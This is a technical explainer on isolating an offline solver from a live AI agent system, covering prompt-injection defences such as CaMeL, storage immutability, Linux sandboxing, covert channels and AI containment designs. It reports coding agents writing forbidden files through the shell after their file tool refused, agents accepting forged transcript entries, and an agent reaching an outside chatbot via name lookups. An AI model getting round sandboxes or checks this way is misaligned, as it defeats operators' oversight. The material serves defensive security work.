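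Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies and compared it with Randori, an agent they built themselves. They tried each of 16 tasks three times. Some attacked runs of CaMeL did not finish, which is why the totals in the last column differ:

| System and model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
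|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Separating the two models therefore stops most of the attacks. The policies stop the few that remain, but they also prevent nearly half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete. According to Garby and colleagues, separation is so effective because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. A plan for summarising transactions, for instance, would not include a payment.

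Both comparisons come from people presenting competing systems, and the small number of banking tasks leaves wide margins of error. Still, in both, CaMeL is very hard to attack but burdensome to use. Randori completes more tasks partly because its plans may specify in advance a particular piece of untrusted data to trust. This led to both of its failures, in which the user had asked it to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced the file.

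### What the formal work guarantees

Several papers from 2026 try to prove guarantees that a benchmark score can't establish. Garby and colleagues created a small programming language for agents where every value carries a label for secrecy and trust. They proved that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, which still allows secret data to affect whether the program finishes. A computer checked the proof, which covers the same program that calls the language model. The theorem still depends on developers labelling each data source correctly.

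They also found two ways CaMeL's own tracking can leak. First, if a program changes a variable only when a secret condition holds, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change happens. Otherwise, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. Second, CaMeL retries after a failure, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret. Because the retry loop is outside the tracked part of the system, an attacker could repeat the process and collect the entire secret bit by bit.

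If an exporter returned its decision on each file to the live system, the live system could submit one variation after another, learn the exporter's rules and search for a file that passes. The exporter should therefore send error messages to the operators and no reply to the live system.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) argues that noninterference is too strict for useful agents. A calendar assistant that tells people when its owner is free discloses private data by design. Dongol instead compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak.

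One of his machine-checked theorems concerns when to remove an agent's tools. The agent is relatively secure for any plan if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the control software has permanently revoked every tool that a hidden instruction could use. The theorem assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single action, that secrets do not affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees messages but not when they arrive. If the tools remain available even briefly after the first read, the proof fails, because the model may act during the gap. Any language model that helps the exporter read work orders should therefore lose its tools before it opens the first order.

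The timing of messages can leak information even when their text does not. Dongol considers an agent whose owner approves the exact text of each reply. A hidden instruction tells the agent to send private data. The attempt succeeds only if the data is identical to the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early. Someone who can time the reply therefore learns whether the two texts match, which the text alone would not show. This is another reason to release artifacts at fixed times.

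Connecting secure parts can also break their guarantees. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies switched on. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. A hidden instruction in the database did not affect the first agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

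Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. An offline solver that is a language model needs the same separation. Its instructions should be part of its fixed setup, and it should treat everything in the artifact as data.

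None of this prevents false data from leading to a wrong choice among the permitted options. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner has to write a complete plan before it sees anything, with branches for whatever might appear. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add new actions, but could use a fake cookie notice on a web page to make the agent follow the branch for real notices and click a malicious link. In the solver arrangement, a false constraint similarly makes a correctly working solver solve the wrong problem.

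### A valid formula for the wrong problem

The factory's formula is unusually easy to break in this way. Of the eight ways to assign three jobs to two windows, six violate exactly one clause. If the exporter loses any clause, one of those six assignments becomes acceptable. Without the first clause, for example, the solver will put jobs 1 and 2 in the second window and job 3 in the first. Counting the clauses would catch this mistake but miss a wrong sign. Reversing the sign of any one of the twelve numbers also makes the formula solvable. The file would still have six clauses in valid DIMACS format, and a program that checked the answer against the altered formula would accept the answer.

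If the constraints are already in a database, the exporter can produce the clauses from a template that people have checked once. Free text is harder because something has to interpret it, often a language model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to limit the model's freedom. The system extends CaMeL with a program that checks an agent's plan against rules before any tool runs. To turn a user's request into these rules, a language model proposes requirements from a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary software then rejects any that are malformed or refer to nonexistent tools, and translates the rest into logic.

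This procedure cannot detect a requirement that the model left out or misunderstood. An example from the paper's own introduction shows how easily that can happen. The rule in English is that an incident ticket must exist for all steps, and that someone must resolve it or escalate it to the response team before the work ends. The logical version is:

Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

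This formula requires any open ticket to be closed later. An agent that never opened a ticket would satisfy the formula but break the rule. The formula also omits the option of escalating the ticket, unless "closed" is meant to include it. Nikolaou and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, not a tested translation, but a format check would accept it.

AgentDojo's banking tests give a rough idea of how often language models turn ordinary requests into correct programs. With CaMeL's policies switched off and no attacks, the two models completed 67% and 71% of the tasks. The tests measure task completion, not translation into logic, so the failures include other errors as well as misunderstood requests. The completion rates are still low enough that operators should check a model's translation before releasing it.

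The operators can test a translation before release. With three jobs, a program can try all eight assignments and check that the formula accepts the same ones as the original rule. With 300 jobs there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, and a random sample would almost certainly miss a single lost clause, because a random schedule breaks thousands of other clauses, so both the formula and the rule would reject it. It is better to test each pair of jobs separately. A program inside the quarantine store can also turn the clauses back into fixed sentences with the real names restored, such as "the pump inspection and the filter change must use different windows". A person can then compare these sentences with the work orders.

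The prescribed order allows another check. If two teams independently write exporters and give them the same records and table of numbers, the programs should produce identical files, and any difference points to an error in at least one of them. But this check won't catch gaps in the records. If nobody at the factory wrote down that two jobs cannot share a window, both exporters will leave the rule out and their files will still match.

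## What do write-once storage and read-only mounts add?

Checking an artifact achieves little if someone can change the file after a person has approved it. Write-once storage prevents anyone on the live system's side from altering an artifact once the exporter has released it. A read-only mount, which lets the solver's machine read the file system but not write to it, stops the solver from sending anything back on the medium that brought the artifact.

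A read-only mount and write-once storage can each be used without the other. If the factory's operators attach an ordinary disk to the solver's machine as read-only while the live system can still write to it, the solver cannot use the disk to reply, but the live system can replace the approved formula. If they instead put the formula on a recordable disc with space left over and insert it in a drive that can record, nobody can change the formula, but the solver could add a file for anyone who later gets the disc back.

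A Linux bind mount makes a directory appear in a second place. According to Debian's *MOUNT(8)*, making the second place read-only leaves the original file system writable, so this setting restricts the consumer but not the producer.

### How each mechanism works

A drive's laser records a write-once optical disc by making permanent marks that no drive can erase. But many such discs allow further recording sessions, and a later session can add a new directory that hides the earlier files. The operators should therefore close the disc when they record it, so that drives will not add anything to it later.

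A retention lock prevents a storage service from overwriting or deleting a record before a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that in Amazon's S3 storage service, the lock protects one version of a file, not its name. If someone saves another file under the same name, S3 keeps the locked version but makes the new file the current one. An ordinary delete request returns a success message but only places a "delete marker" on top of the locked version. A program that requests the artifact by name may therefore get a different file or none, so it should request the exact version. The solver has no network and cannot use such a service, so a retention lock is better suited to the exporter's archive, from which the operators can copy an artifact to a disc.

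Linux can also protect single files with attributes. The manual page *chattr(1)* says that a program can only add to the end of an append-only file, and cannot change, rename or delete an immutable one. Ubuntu's manual adds that the append-only rule applies even to the superuser, the account with full control of the machine, until someone clears the attribute. Append-only suits a manifest (the running list of released artifacts), and immutable suits the artifacts themselves. A program that already has a file open for writing when either attribute is set can keep writing to it.

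A read-only mount prevents users from changing files, but the file system itself may still write to the disk, for instance to finish changes left in its journal, a log that it uses to recover from crashes. Dave Chinner (2024) tells a Linux user in *Modification of block device by R/O mount* that this is the intended behavior. These writes carry no message from the solver, but they can change the digest of the whole disk, so that it no longer matches. Operators can prevent them on common Linux file systems with the `noload` mount option, or by setting the entire device to read-only.

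Two further Linux mechanisms, dm-verity and fs-verity, detect changes with a tree of hashes. A hash here is a short value computed from data, designed so that nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same value. For example, the system divides the formula for 300 jobs, padded to 1,048,576 bytes, into 256 blocks of 4,096 bytes. It calculates a 32-byte hash of each block, and these hashes exactly fill two more blocks. It then hashes those two blocks, puts the results in one last block and hashes that block to get the root hash. To check any block of the formula later, the system needs only that block and the two blocks of hashes above it. If a byte has changed, the hashes no longer match and the read fails.

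dm-verity protects a whole device, which it makes read-only. It is only as good as the root hash it starts with, because, as the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns, nothing beyond that hash vouches for the data. Two of its options also weaken it. One checks each data block only the first time the system reads it, so later tampering on a running system goes unnoticed. Another logs corrupted blocks but still hands them over. The operators should leave both off.

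fs-verity protects single files on a file system that otherwise stays writable. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, nobody can open a protected file for writing, but people can still rename it, delete it or change its timestamps. Someone could delete the artifact and put another protected file in its place. To notice this, the reader has to compare the file's digest with one from a trusted source.

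The mechanisms also differ in who can undo them:

| Mechanism | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed write-once disc | Producer and consumer | Nobody, but anyone holding the disc can destroy or swap it |
| Retention lock, governance mode | Producer | Users with a special bypass permission |
| Retention lock, compliance mode | Producer | Nobody before the set date, except by deleting the whole account |
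| Legal hold (a lock with no end date) | Producer | Users with permission to place or remove holds |
| Append-only or immutable attribute | Every program on that machine | The superuser, or a program with the `CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE` privilege |
| Read-only mount | Consumer | An administrator who remounts it as writable |
| dm-verity | Consumer, and exposes changes by the producer | An administrator who sets up the device again with another root hash |
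| fs-verity | Producer and consumer, for the contents only | Anyone allowed to delete and replace the file |

Governance mode is easy to override for anyone with permission to bypass it. The request must include a bypass instruction, but AWS's web console adds it by default, so these users can delete a locked artifact there as if it had no lock.

### Protection that covers only one tool

Most of the software protections in the table fail if the live system has an administrator's rights. Even without those rights, an agent may get around a restriction that its own software enforces in only one place. Li, Huang and colleagues found this in a study of three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026).

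They ran each of the three agents in a fresh container with no route to the internet and connected them all to the same language model. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that called the agent's tools directly, which showed what the surrounding software would block regardless of the model's behavior. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the agent's workspace, even in "bypass" mode, which skips the usual approvals. However, a shell command was able to write to the same location. In bypass mode, shell commands could also write outside the workspace in the other two agents.

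With the real model in control, Gemini CLI wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs, four times after its file tool had refused. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 57%, and the tests covered only one model and one version of each agent. But the scripted result shows that the shell can write the file, regardless of how often a model tries it.

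An agent trying to finish the factory's schedule could reach a quarantine folder in the same way. The operators should therefore enforce the restriction on every process the agent can start. They can keep the store under a user account that the agent's account cannot access or, better, on a machine the agent cannot reach. Codex CLI's stricter modes come closer to this, because the operating system enforces their sandbox.

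When Li and colleagues deleted a file of notes that an agent had written, its text survived in the session transcript. Web content that the agents had fetched also stayed in the transcript in all 15 runs. Moving the work orders into quarantine therefore doesn't remove the problem from the live system if the agent can resume the old session. The operators also need to quarantine the transcript and start a new session.

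An agent's transcript can't be relied on as a record. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Both, along with a third agent, accepted a forged entry as a user's message when they resumed a session. The manifest therefore has to be stored where the agent cannot write.

### The sealed hand-off

A safe transfer combines both properties in a fixed order. These are standard precautions put together for the offline solver, not a published procedure:

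1. **Write.** The exporter writes the artifact to a temporary place that the solver's side never reads, so nobody can pick up half a file.
2. **Close.** The exporter closes the file, and no other program may have it open for writing. fs-verity enforces this by refusing to seal a file that any program could still write to.
3. **Hash.** A separate program calculates the file's digest with SHA-256, a standard method whose result fits in 64 characters. The person who approves the release approves the file with that digest.
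4. **Record.** The program adds the artifact's number, size and digest to the append-only manifest.
5. **Seal.** The operators record the file on a write-once disc and close the disc, or apply another of the protections above.
6. **Detach.** They disconnect the medium from the live system's side, after the file system has finished all its writing.
7. **Attach.** They connect it to the solver's machine as read-only, preferably in a drive that cannot record.
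8. **Verify.** A small program on the solver's side calculates the digest again and compares it with the one in the manifest.
9. **Read.** The solver opens the artifact only if the two digests match.

The digest for step 8 should arrive by a different route from the artifact. If both are on one disc, anyone who swaps the disc can supply a false artifact with a matching digest. A person can carry the digest's 64 characters on paper, or the exporter can add a digital signature that the solver's machine checks with a key already stored there.

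The order matters because of an old weakness called "time of check to time of use". A program checks a file, someone changes the file, and the program then uses the changed version. Li and colleagues found a related gap in all three coding agents. If someone edited a file after an agent had read it, a scripted shell command could overwrite the edit. Only Claude Code's own writing tool checked for newer changes. The real model preserved the edit in all 99 valid runs, usually because it read the file again or only added to it, but the software doesn't require it to do either.

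In the sealed hand-off, nobody on the live side can reach the medium after step 6, and no program on the solver's side can write to it after step 7. The file that passes the check in step 8 is therefore the one that the solver reads in step 9, unless the drive has malicious firmware that could supply the correct data for the check and different data to the solver. fs-verity guards against this by checking data each time the system loads it from the disk. For a small artifact, such as the factory's 52-byte formula for three jobs, a simpler solution is for the verifying program to copy the whole file into memory, hash that copy and give it to the solver.

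If the operators find a mistake in a released artifact, they should issue a new one with its own number and digest, and note in the manifest which artifact it replaces. Editing the old file would destroy the evidence of what the solver received, and would require some way to write to sealed storage, which an attacker could also use. Each solver answer should include the digest of the artifact it was computed from, so that nobody applies a schedule for the faulty formula to the corrected one.

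### A similar hand-off in ransomware research

*SAFARI* (Compagnucci, Callegati and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one machine also finishes its work before another reads the results. The system is for studying ransomware, malicious software that encrypts people's files and demands payment. It copies the ransomware and a list of tasks into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. A program inside the virtual machine disconnects the network and then starts the ransomware. When the time limit expires, the system shuts the virtual machine down. A second virtual machine then mounts the first one's disk and compares checksums of its files with a list from before the attack.

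In tests of this method with a ten-minute limit, Phobos ransomware made 98% of the test files unusable, compared with about 30% for LockBit and 12% for WannaCry. The first machine is off by the time the analysis starts, so the ransomware cannot change the files during the comparison. Compagnucci and colleagues also recommend analysing Windows ransomware on Linux, where it is unlikely to start by accident. Likewise, the solver's machine should never run anything from the medium.

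In other respects, an offline solver needs stricter precautions than those Compagnucci and colleagues describe. They do not specify a read-only mount, which would protect the infected disk from changes during the analysis. Their analysis machine also has the infected disk and the permanent results disk attached at the same time, so any ransomware that started there could reach both. They compute checksums with MD5, an older method for which people can deliberately construct two files with the same checksum. MD5 is adequate for finding encrypted files, but a manifest used to detect deliberate substitution needs a stronger method, such as SHA-256.

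### Signals that shared storage can carry back

If the medium never returns from the solver's side, it cannot carry a message back. Operators may be tempted to share a disk between two virtual machines instead, or to reuse a medium, which can also spread malicious software. In those cases the solver may be able to signal without changing any file:

| Signal | How the solver could use it | How to close it |
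|---|---|---|
| Access times | Read some files and leave others, while the file system records when each was last read | The `noatime` mount option, or the `A` attribute on each file |
| Locks | Hold a lock on a file for 1 and release it for 0 | A separate copy of the artifact for the solver, on a file system that the live side does not use |
| Free space | Create or delete temporary files on a disk whose free space the live side can see | A fixed amount of temporary space in memory or on the solver's own disk |

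A program can send 20 bits by choosing which of 20 artifacts on a shared disk to read. Locks are harder to deal with than access times. Linux lets a program lock a file it has opened only for reading, so a read-only mount does not prevent a version of Lampson's file-lock trick, and no general mount option turns such locks off.

These settings also don't stop programs from signaling through changes in a shared machine's speed, a channel Lampson identified. Even reading a file can send such a signal, because a file usually loads faster if another program on the same machine has just read it. Running the programs on separate hardware closes this channel.

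### Faithful copies of bad artifacts

Immutability preserves a wrong or harmful artifact just as it preserves a good one. If, at step 3, the artifact already lacks a clause or contains an attack on the solver's parser, its digest will still match at every later stage. A matching digest shows that the solver has the file the exporter released, but not that the file was correct or safe to release.

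A lock can make a mistake harder to repair. Suppose an artifact includes the technician's telephone number by mistake, and the exporter's archive locks the file in compliance mode for five years. Nobody can shorten that period, so the number stays in the archive unless the factory deletes its entire account. AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode first, where an authorised user can still remove a file. If the only copy is on a disc, the operators can shred the disc.

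## How is the solver cut off from the network and from other programs?

A disc that the solver cannot write to closes only one route back to the live system. To close the others, the operators can either use software to block the solver's access to sockets on an ordinary computer or run the solver on a separate computer with no network link.

Removing sockets is weaker than an air gap because the computer is still connected to a network, and only the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware) keeps the solver from using it. A solver that takes over the machine by exploiting a flaw in the kernel can also use the network, whereas an air-gapped machine has no network connection to use.

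A solver without sockets may also be able to send data through another program's sockets. Suppose the factory's solver can write to a shared temporary folder, and a backup program copies that folder to a remote server every night. Anything the solver puts in the folder will reach the remote server, even though the solver never opens a socket.

An air-gapped machine still needs the software controls, because a hostile solver could tamper with the other programs running there, including the one that verifies the artifact's digest and the one that passes answers to the return path.

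### Closing the channels on one Linux machine

Linux has two main tools for isolating a program. A namespace gives a group of processes a private version of some system resource, such as the network interfaces or the list of running programs. A seccomp filter checks each system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel, and can refuse the call or stop the program.

| Channel | Control | What the control leaves open |
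|---|---|---|
| Network interfaces | An empty network namespace | Sockets that are already open, and local sockets with a file path |
| Creating sockets | A seccomp allowlist that omits every call for making one | Sockets that are already open |
| Local sockets | The network namespace for abstract names, and a private view of the file system for file paths | Any socket file in a folder that the operators share with the solver |
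| Shared memory and message queues | A separate IPC (inter-process communication) namespace and a private `/dev/shm` folder | Ordinary files that two programs both load into memory |
| Other processes | A separate process namespace with its own `/proc` folder | Programs outside it can still see and control the solver |
| Inherited open files | Closing everything except the artifact, the answer file and an error log | Whatever is at the other end of those three |
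| Devices | A `/dev` folder with a few harmless entries, and no privilege to add more | Flaws in the drivers that remain |
| Links to the host | No shared folders, clipboard, control sockets or virtual machine sockets | Changes in the speed of shared hardware |

A new network namespace contains only a loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to reach each other, and Linux leaves it switched off. A physical network card can belong to only one namespace at a time, so the solver in the new namespace has no card to send through.

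The network namespace isolates only some local sockets, however. Linux identifies a local socket by either an abstract name or a file path. The namespace separates the abstract names, but a program can still connect through a socket file from another namespace if it can reach the file and has permission to use it. Docker, a common container program, takes its commands through such a file. Sharing that file with a container gives programs inside it control of the host, because they can use the file to make Docker start a second container with access to the host's whole disk.

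A seccomp filter should list the system calls that the solver may make and refuse all others. In seccomp's strict mode, a program can only read and write files that are already open, exit, and return from a signal. A solver also needs to request memory, so its list must be somewhat longer. Listing forbidden calls instead is riskier because Linux offers more than one way to create a socket. For example, a program can queue the operation through io_uring, a newer interface, and seccomp does not check queued operations. A filter that blocks only the `socket` call would miss this, whereas an allowlist blocks io_uring unless someone adds it.

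An allowlist can also fail, because the kernel identifies calls by number, and on Intel-compatible processors the numbers differ between 64-bit and 32-bit programs. In the 64-bit list, number 102 is `getuid`, which only returns the user's identity, but in the 32-bit list it is `socketcall`, which can create and connect a socket. A filter that allows number 102 without checking which list applies could let the solver open a socket.

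Neither the namespace nor the filter disables a socket that is already open. The socket stays attached to the network namespace where it was created, and the solver can send data through it with the ordinary read and write calls that it needs for its files. A small launcher program should therefore prepare everything in this order:

1. Open the artifact for reading, and an empty answer file with a size limit for writing.
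2. Create the new namespaces, with no network card and a file system that holds little besides the solver.
3. Close every other open file.
4. Give up administrator privileges, and set the flag that prevents the process from regaining them.
5. Install the seccomp filter, which nobody can then remove from the process.
6. Start the solver.

The filter has to permit the system call that starts the solver. The solver could use the same call to start another program, but that program would inherit the filter, so it could make only the system calls the solver can.

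Agent products use the same features more loosely. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenShell, Nvidia's system for running agents, uses seccomp to catch every socket call an agent makes and pass it to a supervisor, which decides whether to open the real connection. OpenShell also uses Landlock, another Linux feature, to restrict which files the agent can reach. An offline solver doesn't need a supervisor for its connections, because the kernel can refuse them all.

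### Five degrees of separation

The controls above all rely on one kernel. The operators can reduce what the solver shares with other programs by moving it further away:

| Degree | What the solver still shares | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, the hardware and often part of the file system | The kernel, the launcher and the seccomp list |
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | The kernel, the container software and the list of shared folders |
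| Small virtual machine | The hardware and a few simulated devices | The processor's virtualization features, the host's kernel and the program that simulates the devices |
| Dedicated host | Network equipment and any remote-management link | Switches, firewalls, the management controller and the people who configure them |
| Physically separate machine | Carried media, people, and the room and its power supply | The people, the media, the hardware and the checks at each transfer |

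A container is a process with most of the namespaces already set up, so it depends on the same kernel as other processes on the host. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the recently disclosed Copy Fail flaw as an example of the risk. The flaw let a program gain extra privileges in the Linux kernel and went unnoticed for nearly a decade, during which even a correctly configured container could have failed. gVisor, a container system from Google, reduces this risk by handling most system calls in a separate program, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

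A small virtual machine has its own kernel. If the solver takes over that kernel, it still has to break out through the simulated devices or the processor's virtualization features. Firecracker, a program for running such machines, simulates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Firecracker starts a machine in a few hundred milliseconds, so the operators can create a new one for each problem and delete it afterwards. Deleting the machine also stops the solver from keeping data between problems, one of the leaks Lampson described.

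A dedicated host runs only the solver, which closes the timing channels between programs on shared hardware, but the host may still have a network cable. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that often has its own network port and works even when the main system is off. So the degrees of isolation are not a strict ranking. A virtual machine with no network card may be harder to send data out of than a dedicated host behind a badly configured firewall.

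If the solver runs on a physically separate machine, the operators have to remove every link, including the management port and any Wi-Fi or Bluetooth hardware. If they only switch a wireless card off in the settings, software can switch it back on. Even separate machines can exchange signals through sound, heat or radio, but only at close range.

### Four published designs

Semantic Quorum Assurance, Tracekit Box and Airlock are working software, while Guillotine is a proposal. All four were designed for AI systems that need some outside contact, so each keeps at least one channel that an offline solver could work without.

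*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a panel of language models to review changes that an AI agent proposes to cloud systems. Each reviewer runs in a gVisor container with networking disabled and the relevant system data in a read-only file. The system destroys the container after the reviewer votes. This setup resembles an offline solver, except that the reviewer also has a local socket to a model proxy, a program that forwards the reviewer's prompts to a language model run by an outside company and returns the replies.

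The reviewer's text therefore leaves the building through the proxy, even though the reviewer's container has no network. The proxy first tries to remove passwords, internal addresses and random-looking strings. This should stop accidental leaks, but a strategic sender of the kind Schroeder de Witt describes could still signal one bit by choosing between two ordinary words. If the solver is a language model, the operators should store the whole model on the solver's machine so that it doesn't need a proxy.

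He and Yu built a prototype and tested it on 500 invented changes to cloud systems. The panel reduced the share of unsafe changes approved to 0.3%, from 18.5% when one model checked its own proposal. It took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. The tests measured the reviewers' judgement and did not check whether the isolation holds.

Tracekit Box runs each agent in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. The machine does have vsock, a type of socket that connects a virtual machine to its host. The host opens three vsock ports, one for sending commands in, one for requests to the internet and one for settings at startup. A signing program outside the virtual machine decides whether to allow each command and connection, and records the decision. The agent's file changes come back as a patch, which a person can apply after the signing program has approved every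 file.

Without a network card, the agent cannot look up internet names by itself. A lookup can leak data because a program can put a secret in the name it asks about, and the request travels to whoever runs that part of the internet's directory. Ghosh cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 about an agent that reached an outside chatbot in this way, through a route that its network filter did not cover. For the same reason, Tracekit Box does not look up an unapproved name until a person has agreed to the connection.

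Ghosh tested the system with 13 scripted checks on real hardware, and it passed them all. In one check, the virtual machine listed its network interfaces, and the only one was the loopback. Tests with random malformed input exposed nine faults, which Ghosh has since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real password to the wrong website while the record named the right one. That fault was in the program that handles internet requests. An offline solver can leave out both that program and its port. Ghosh has not yet tested the system against a capable agent that is trying to escape. The first version runs without Firecracker's "jailer", an extra layer that confines the virtual machine program itself.

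Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, go further by not trusting the host. Their system, Airlock (unrelated to the gate of the same name in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*), puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Some recent processors can run these machines, whose memory even the host's operating system cannot read. All of the agent's file and network requests go to the supervisor's machine through memory that the host cannot read. Even if the agent takes over its own kernel, it cannot change the rules or the supervisor's log.

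The isolation depends on the supervisor's machine, the processor and the processor's built-in software working correctly. Some covert channels to the host remain. The agent's machine still contacts the host when it uses certain simulated device settings, so an agent working with a hostile host could encode data in the values of those settings or their timing. The agent could also signal to the host by competing for shared hardware.

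Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that the prototype works, and measured its speed on a development board that approximates the intended hardware. Network throughput fell by 51% to 70%, which would hardly matter for one small artifact. Airlock's approach may be useful to operators who rent the solver's computer from a cloud company, because they cannot inspect the host. Operators who own the computer can instead run only the solver on it.

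*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new hardware for confining AI models that might be catastrophically dangerous. The model would run on its own processor cores with its own memory. The hypervisor, the software that supervises the model, would run on other cores, and the model's cores would have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. To use a device, the model would write a request in a small shared area and signal the hypervisor, which would check the request and operate the device itself. The hardware would limit how often the model can signal, so it could not overwhelm the hypervisor.

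The hypervisor could also pause the model, inspect its memory and erase traces in the processor where the model might hide information for later. In a "severed" mode, the model loses all its ports but stays switched on for examination. If the software fails, machinery could disconnect the network cables or flood the data centre. Mickens and colleagues include the chips, the hypervisor, the physical safeguards and a program for detecting misbehavior in the trusted base. They only partly trust the administrators, who would have to vote on important decisions.

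An offline solver could get much of this protection today from a second ordinary computer, which also has its own processor and memory. That setup would lack Guillotine's ability to watch the model while it works.

### Testing with forbidden actions

A configuration file shows what the operators intended. To find out what the solver can actually do, they can run a probe, a small program that attempts forbidden actions under the solver's restrictions.

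*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes AFS, a platform for scientific AI agents that uses such a probe. Before the platform selects an isolation method, the probe attempts a write and a network connection and records the results. On a Mac, the platform can block forbidden writes and network access, but cannot limit memory or the number of processes. It records such gaps with each run. If it cannot enforce the limits on writing, it does not start. If other protections are missing, including the network block, it may start anyway. An offline solver should not start in either case.

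For the factory's solver, a probe could try to:

- create each type of socket, including through io_uring
- connect to a test program that the operators run elsewhere on the machine
- change the artifact
- open a device or a second file
- send a signal to another process

The operators should also run the probe once without restrictions to confirm that every attempt succeeds. Otherwise, a failed connection might only mean that the test program was switched off. They should repeat the probe after each update, because a new kernel may add ways to communicate.

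A probe can only show that the routes it tried were closed when it ran. For example, a probe written by someone who didn't yet know about io_uring could not have tested that route.

### Links that are open only some of the time

Isolation can also fail on a schedule. Suppose a maintenance program connects the solver's machine to the network for one hour every day to fetch updates. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, gives simple formulas for this situation. If a cycle has T equal periods and the link is open during one of them, an inspection at a random time misses it with probability:

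(T − 1) / T

An inspector who watches for w periods in a row, starting at random, finds it with probability:

min(1, w / T)

If the link is open for one hour in 24, a single inspection misses it 23 times out of 24, or about 96% of the time. A six-hour watch finds it with probability 6/24, or 25%. The formula counts in whole hours, so if the watch can start at any minute and the inspector notices even a brief overlap, the chance rises to 7/24, or about 29%. The operators would need 71 separate inspections at random times to have a 95% chance of finding the link.

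These figures assume the schedule is fixed. If an attacker can wait until the inspector leaves before opening the link, an inspector who watches for less than the whole cycle will find nothing. A solver that can leave a scheduled program on its machine could also wait for the open hour, which is another reason to delete everything between problems.

Takashita checked the formulas by simulating a network of 16,384 nodes whose connections changed in a repeating cycle of 14 steps. The two halves of the network were connected during only one step, so an observer would see no link between them 93% of the time. An observer who watched for seven steps and blocked every link they saw kept the halves apart in 55% of trials, close to the predicted 50%.

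Most networks do not change this much. Takashita compared daily and monthly records of the connections between the networks that make up the internet. Among networks present in the first record, the number of links that had crossed a given boundary over two years was typically no more than twice the number visible in a single record. Including networks that joined later, it was up to 2.9 times as high. Inspections are therefore most misleading where connections are scheduled deliberately, as in an air gap with planned transfers.

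The operators of an air gap choose when each transfer happens, though, so they can inspect the medium at that moment instead of guessing when to look. For other links, such as a network port that should stay empty, a continuous record is better than random inspections.

### Checking declared paths

Operators can examine a program's code for everything it could do, instead of watching what it does. Takashita tried this on a trading application with an AI component that was not supposed to place orders. An existing test searched the component's main file for forbidden text such as `place_order`, but that name appeared nowhere in the application. The functions that placed and sold orders had other names, which nobody had added to the test's list.

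Takashita wrote a map that lists, for each place where outside input enters the application, the dangerous actions that input is allowed to lead to. A checker then traces which functions call which others and reports any path to an action that the map does not allow. The checker also will not run if the code contains certain destinations missing from the map, such as a new file to write to.

To compare the two methods, Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the application. The checker caught all eight, while the text search caught only the two in which the forbidden text appeared word for word in the file it searched. For example, the text search missed an order placed through a helper function in another file.

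The study is a preprint by a single author, who wrote the application and the checker and chose the holes. In a test on a second application by the same author, the checker at first reported that three of 38 entry points could reach a dangerous action, when 11 could. It had missed one way of sending messages between parts of the program and one way of writing a module's name. After repairs, it found all 11 and caught both of the holes planted there. It still could not trace about 70% of the function calls in the trading application's Python code, although Takashita says that nearly all of these were harmless.

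Takashita also asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools and sort their effects into ten types, such as writing files or contacting a person. Removing every tool named for a given effect but leaving the shell failed to block five of the ten types, because the agent could produce the same effects with shell commands. The inventory covers one session, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions. Still, Li and colleagues saw the same problem in Gemini CLI, where the shell wrote a file after the file tool had blocked the write.

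An offline solver suits this kind of check because it is allowed only to read one file and write one other. Any path in its code to a call that creates a socket or starts a program is an error, and the operators can remove that code before they build the solver. The check works less well on solvers that load extra code while running, since there may be no fixed set of paths to trace.

### Proofs of a containment layer

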